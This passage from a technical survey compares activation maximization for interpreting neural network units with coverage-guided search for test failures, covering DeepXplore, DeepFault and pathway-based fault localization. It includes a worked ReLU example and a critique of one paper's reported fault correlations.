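Thompson and colleagues suggested applying their search to features from sparse autoencoders. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, did this for 205 features from a Gemma and a Llama model. They also tried two ways of changing more than one token at a time. In the first, GPT-4o rewrites the candidate texts every 50 rounds. In the second, a language model that can fill gaps replaces tokens every 15 rounds, except for those that activate the feature most and a random selection of the others.

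The comparison used the highest activation that each method reached with text in a set range of fluency. The original search beat the strongest dataset examples on 95% of features. It beat GPT-4o on 97%, although GPT-4o was given those examples and a written description of the feature. The gap-filling version beat the original on 60% of features and lost on 37%.

These scores measure how strongly a text activates a feature, not how well it helps a reader understand the feature. Photographs had produced lower activations than synthetic images, but people made better predictions from them. The fluency range was also generous, allowing a cross-entropy of up to 9. Thompson and colleagues, using a different model and short prompts, counted text as ordinary only below about 6.

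Some cases show that the search can correct a description. The dataset examples that most strongly activated one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search produced higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features. GPT-4o used this description to write texts that activated the feature only weakly, while the search showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Graham and colleagues suggest using such results to write more precise descriptions automatically.

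## Searching for failures compared with searching for a unit's preferred input

The coverage term in DeepXplore's objective is a form of activation maximization. It follows the gradient to raise the activation of one uncovered neuron, but that activation only has to pass the coverage threshold, whereas activation maximization usually continues to a peak.

The two searches differ in how people use the input they find. A tester runs the network on it and checks whether the output is correct, while a researcher who wants to understand the neuron studies the input itself, regardless of the network's output.

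| | Search for failures (DeepXplore) | Search for a preferred input |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A seed that all the networks classify alike | Usually random noise |
| When it stops | When the networks disagree | When the activation hardly rises any more, or after a set number of steps |
| Limits on the input | The system could plausibly receive it | A person can make sense of it |
| Oracle | The other networks' answers | None |
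| Product | An input with a wrong answer | Evidence about what the unit responds to |

The starting point and stopping rule don't always distinguish the two kinds of search. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) uses activation maximization to interpret a particle-physics network, and stops at a chosen threshold, as a coverage tool might. Input variables that hardly matter to the network roughly keep their random starting distribution, so the researchers can ignore them.

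Changing only a search's starting point can change the kind of result it produces. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* explains that an unrestricted search from noise often produces an image that looks like static, but one that starts from a photograph of a school bus can produce an adversarial example. The picture still looks like a bus, but the network labels it "ostrich".

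### A worked example

Suppose a network has one unit, which computes ReLU(2a − b) from inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1. The network answers "yes" if the unit's activation is above 0.7, but the right answer is "yes" only if a is above 0.8. The unit counts as covered if its activation is above 0.5.

| Input (a, b) | Activation | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 | No | No |
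| After one step (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Maximum (1, 0) | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Another input (0.9, 0.5) | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

The gradient at the seed is (2, −1), so a step of 0.1 along it adds 0.2 to a and subtracts 0.1 from b. This step covers the unit and produces a failure. Two more steps lead to (1, 0.2), where the network's output is correct again, so a search that checked only its final input would miss the failure.

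Covering the unit doesn't guarantee finding the fault either. A test suite containing only the seed and (0.9, 0.5) has 100% neuron coverage, and the network's output is correct for both.

Coverage does improve the odds of finding a failure in this example. About 20% of inputs picked at random from the whole range are failures. Half of all inputs cover the unit, and every failure is among them, so a random input that covers the unit has a 41% chance of being a failure. But this improvement depends on the fault. If a network fails because a unit stays inactive when it should respond, raising that unit's activation leads away from the failures.

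The maximum at (1, 0) shows that a raises the activation and b lowers it, but not by how much, because any unit with a positive weight on a and a negative weight on b has its maximum there. Fixing the input's length at 1 instead, following Erhan and colleagues, makes the best input about (0.89, −0.45), which points in the same direction as the weights.

However, b can't be negative in this example, so a tester couldn't use that input. Erhan and colleagues accepted such invalid inputs. They got worse results when they kept the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, and they argued that a picture of what a unit detects doesn't have to be a valid input.

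### Starting from an inactive unit

Both searches get stuck if they start where the unit is inactive. At the input (0.2, 0.7), the sum 2a − b is −0.3, so the unit outputs 0 and the gradient is (0, 0).

This is a particular problem for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because an uncovered ReLU has output zero on every test so far. DeepXplore does not address this directly, but a later seed may already activate the neuron slightly, or the changes the disagreement term makes to the image may activate it by chance.

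Erhan and colleagues maximized the sum before the activation function, which avoids the problem at the chosen unit. In the example, that sum has the gradient (2, −1) everywhere, so one step with a step size of 0.1 moves the input from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.6), where the unit is active. But inactive ReLUs in earlier layers can still block the gradient. The networks of Erhan and colleagues used the sigmoid, a smoother function that never becomes completely flat.

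Later tools change the ReLUs themselves. The feature visualization library visual replaces them for the first 16 steps with versions designed to let a gradient through. Another option is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number, often 0.01, instead of turning them into zero. With leaky ReLUs, the gradient at (0.2, 0.7) is (0.02, −0.01), so the search can move again, but it needs about 60 steps of 0.1 to activate the unit.

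Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, use the leaky ReLU only to calculate the gradient. The network's activations stay the same, so the search still maximizes the original unit. They tested this on the class scores of ResNet18, an image classifier. After 500 steps without smoothing, the average score was about 330, compared with 300 for the ordinary search. With light blurring and rotation, it was about 130, compared with 100.

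The size of the leak affects what the search produces. With a leak of 0.3, far above the best range, the search for the class "poncho" produced something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues suspect that part of the network specializes in faces and dominates the search at that setting.

When a search gets stuck, a tester loses one possible test, but a researcher can end up with a false description of the unit. Linse and colleagues show this with a function that applies a ReLU to every pixel and adds up the results. Pixel values range from −1 for black to 1 for white, so an all-white image gives the highest total. If the search starts from noise, the pixels below zero never change, and someone looking at the result might conclude that the function responds to speckle.

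Leaky ReLUs solve that case but not every case. In another example from Linse and colleagues, a function of one pixel is 0.98 at white, 0.1 at black and 0 at mid-grey. A search that starts with a dark pixel moves to black and stays there.

### What would prove each result wrong

The output at (0.6, 0.4) is a failure only if the right answer is "no". If someone who knows the task better shows that the answer is "yes", or that the input makes no sense, there is no failure, as with many of the altered images in Riccio and Tonella's study.

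Testing the description "this unit responds to high a and low b" requires comparing its predictions with the unit's activations on new inputs, because a correct label can't confirm or refute it. For example, the description implies that (0.9, 0.1) activates the unit more than (0.9, 0.6), and the activations are indeed 1.7 and 1.2. If such predictions often failed, the description would be wrong even if the network labeled every input correctly.

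*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* reports a test of this kind on a network that recognizes activities in videos. The researchers searched for videos that would produce a given label, such as a basketball game, and got what looked like unrelated frames. This suggested that the network ignores the order of events. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's top answers stayed similar.

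### Activating suspect neurons

Some tools use activation maximization to search for failures in a more targeted way than DeepXplore. They look for neurons that may cause known errors, then create inputs that activate those neurons.

The idea comes from fault localization, which looks for the part of a program that causes its failures. One common method ranks each line by how often it runs in failed and passed tests. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this to neurons. One of the scores they used, called Tarantula, is:

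suspiciousness = f / (f + p)

Here f is the share of failed tests on which the neuron was active, and p is the share of passed tests on which it was active. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 handwritten sevens and classifies 950 correctly. If a neuron was active on 40 of the misclassified sevens and 95 of the correctly classified ones, f is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the score is 0.89.

DeepFault takes images that the network classifies correctly and averages the gradients of the most suspicious neurons. It then changes each pixel in the direction of this average, by at most 10% of the pixel's range. The tested networks use leaky ReLUs, so inactive neurons still contribute a small gradient.

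Eniser and colleagues also ran the search on randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often three digit-recognition networks still classified the altered images correctly when Tarantula was used to choose the suspicious neurons.

| Network | 1 suspect neuron | 1 random neuron | 10 suspect neurons | 10 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 30 neurons | 26% | 59% | 23% | 75% |
| 6 layers of 25 neurons | 30% | 49% | 40% | 86% |
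| 8 layers of 20 neurons | 16% | 39% | 13% | 87% |

Activating suspect neurons clearly caused more errors than activating random ones, but even a single random neuron made these small networks wrong on 41% to 61% of the images. Ten random neurons caused fewer errors than one, perhaps because their gradients pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only two of the three suspiciousness scores did significantly better than random choice.

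Eniser and colleagues conclude that the suspect neurons are insufficiently trained. But they analysed each class separately, and a neuron that is active mainly on misclassified sevens might instead be a good detector of ones. Activating it would make the network more likely to classify a seven as a one, even if nothing were wrong with the neuron.

### From suspect neurons to suspect pathways

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, extend DeepFault from separate neurons to pathways that run through all the layers. Their method has four steps:

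1. Start from the network's score for a class and divide it among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. Repeat this back to the input. The result is each neuron's relevance.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the score. If the score is 10 and four neurons have relevances of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the first two are enough.
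3. Calculate how suspicious these neurons are, and choose the highest-scoring ones in each layer as the suspect pathway.
4. Take a correctly classified image and use activation maximization to activate the pathway.

The last step is difficult because activating one neuron can deactivate another. In the worked example, suppose a second unit computes ReLU(b − a). The step from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises the first unit from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers the second from 0.1 to 0. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore work through the layers in order and use an objective that also rewards keeping the earlier layers active.

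The tests covered three digit networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with three different numbers of suspect neurons for each. With the Tarantula score, the networks classified an average of 33% of the altered images correctly, compared with 62% of DeepFault's images. However, the new method changed the digits about twice as much, which may explain part of the difference. The tests also did not include a comparison with random pathways.

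### Does covering a suspect pathway go with failures?

Hashemifar and colleagues report a correlation between 0.90 and 1.0 between covering these pathways and failing tests, but their own results don't support this. Such a correlation would be far stronger than any link between neuron coverage and faults in the studies described earlier.

The next table compares four of the settings. The first two numeric columns give the paper's figures for pathway coverage and failed tests. The last column is calculated from the accuracy the paper reports for the same images.

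| Network, tool and score | Pathway coverage | "Failed tests" | Images the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault, Ochiai | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Second CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault, Tarantula | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| First digit network, pathway method, Tarantula | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| First digit network, pathway method, Ochiai | 1.3% | 1.6% | 53% |

The "failed tests" column seems to show the share of failed tests that activated the pathway. It can't be the failure rate, since it is 100% for a network that got almost every image right. If that reading is right, the figures would follow pathway coverage even if the pathway had nothing to do with failures. For example, if 70% of all tests activated an unrelated pathway, about 70% of the failed tests would too.

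The paper's main result, a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, is the average of this column for the pathway method with Tarantula, but the networks got about 67% of those images wrong.

Using the real failure rates gives very different correlations. There are 18, one for each combination of search method, suspiciousness score and dataset, and each is calculated across the networks and numbers of suspect neurons. They range from −0.87 to 0.83, and ten are negative. This is partly because choosing more suspect neurons makes a pathway easier to cover. With DeepFault and Tarantula on the first digit network, going from one suspect neuron to ten raised coverage from 7% to almost 100%, while the share of images the network got wrong fell from 62% to 43%.

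The researchers chose these neurons because they were active during known failures, so even a real correlation would be little evidence that activating uncovered neurons in general helps find failures. The search also works in the opposite way to a coverage-guided fuzzer, because it keeps returning to parts of the network that the failed tests have already reached.

Hashemifar and colleagues also use a different measure, the share of tests that activate the pathway. If one test in 10,000 activates it, their figure is 0.01%, but an ordinary coverage criterion would count the pathway as covered.

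*DeepFault*'s comparison of suspicious neurons with randomly chosen ones is the best evidence for using known failures to decide where to search next.

### How the two searches can help each other

Activation maximization can help a tester decide whether an uncovered neuron is worth pursuing. The unit in the worked example never exceeds 2, so no input could cover it at a threshold of 2.5. A long search for each neuron's maximum could show whether the hard-to-activate neurons that Pei and colleagues left out can reach the threshold, and what kind of input it takes. A failed search wouldn't prove that a neuron is unreachable, because the search might have got stuck.

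A preferred input can also help a tester decide where to look for failures. In the worked example, b ends at 0 from any starting point where the unit is active, which shows that the unit uses b, even though the right answer depends only on a. A tester who notices this might try a very high b and find (0.82, 1), where the activation is 0.64 and the network wrongly answers "no". Only about one input in 400 fails this way, and a search that raises the activation would move away from these inputs.

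*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes such a failure in a network that writes captions for pictures. The researchers searched for images that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds, which suggested that the network uses a branch as a sign of a bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird.

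The survey's other example is an ordinary programming mistake, in which a program swaps the colour channels of every image before training. The network can still learn to classify the images, so its accuracy may not reveal the mistake. When the researchers trained a network on such images, activation maximization produced pictures with the wrong colours, which shows that a preferred input can expose a fault even when the network gives no wrong answer.

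Tools that search for failures could in turn improve descriptions of a unit. A coverage tool can start from many different seeds and stop at a low threshold, which would provide the moderately activating inputs that a single maximum leaves out. Researchers could then check whether their description predicts the unit's activations on these inputs.

The survey suggests using an objective similar to DeepXplore's disagreement term within a single network, to see how the network distinguishes two kinds of antelope, the impala and the hartebeest. An image that maximizes the hartebeest score is likely to raise the impala score too, so it may not show what distinguishes the two. Maximizing one score while minimizing the other is more likely to show the difference.
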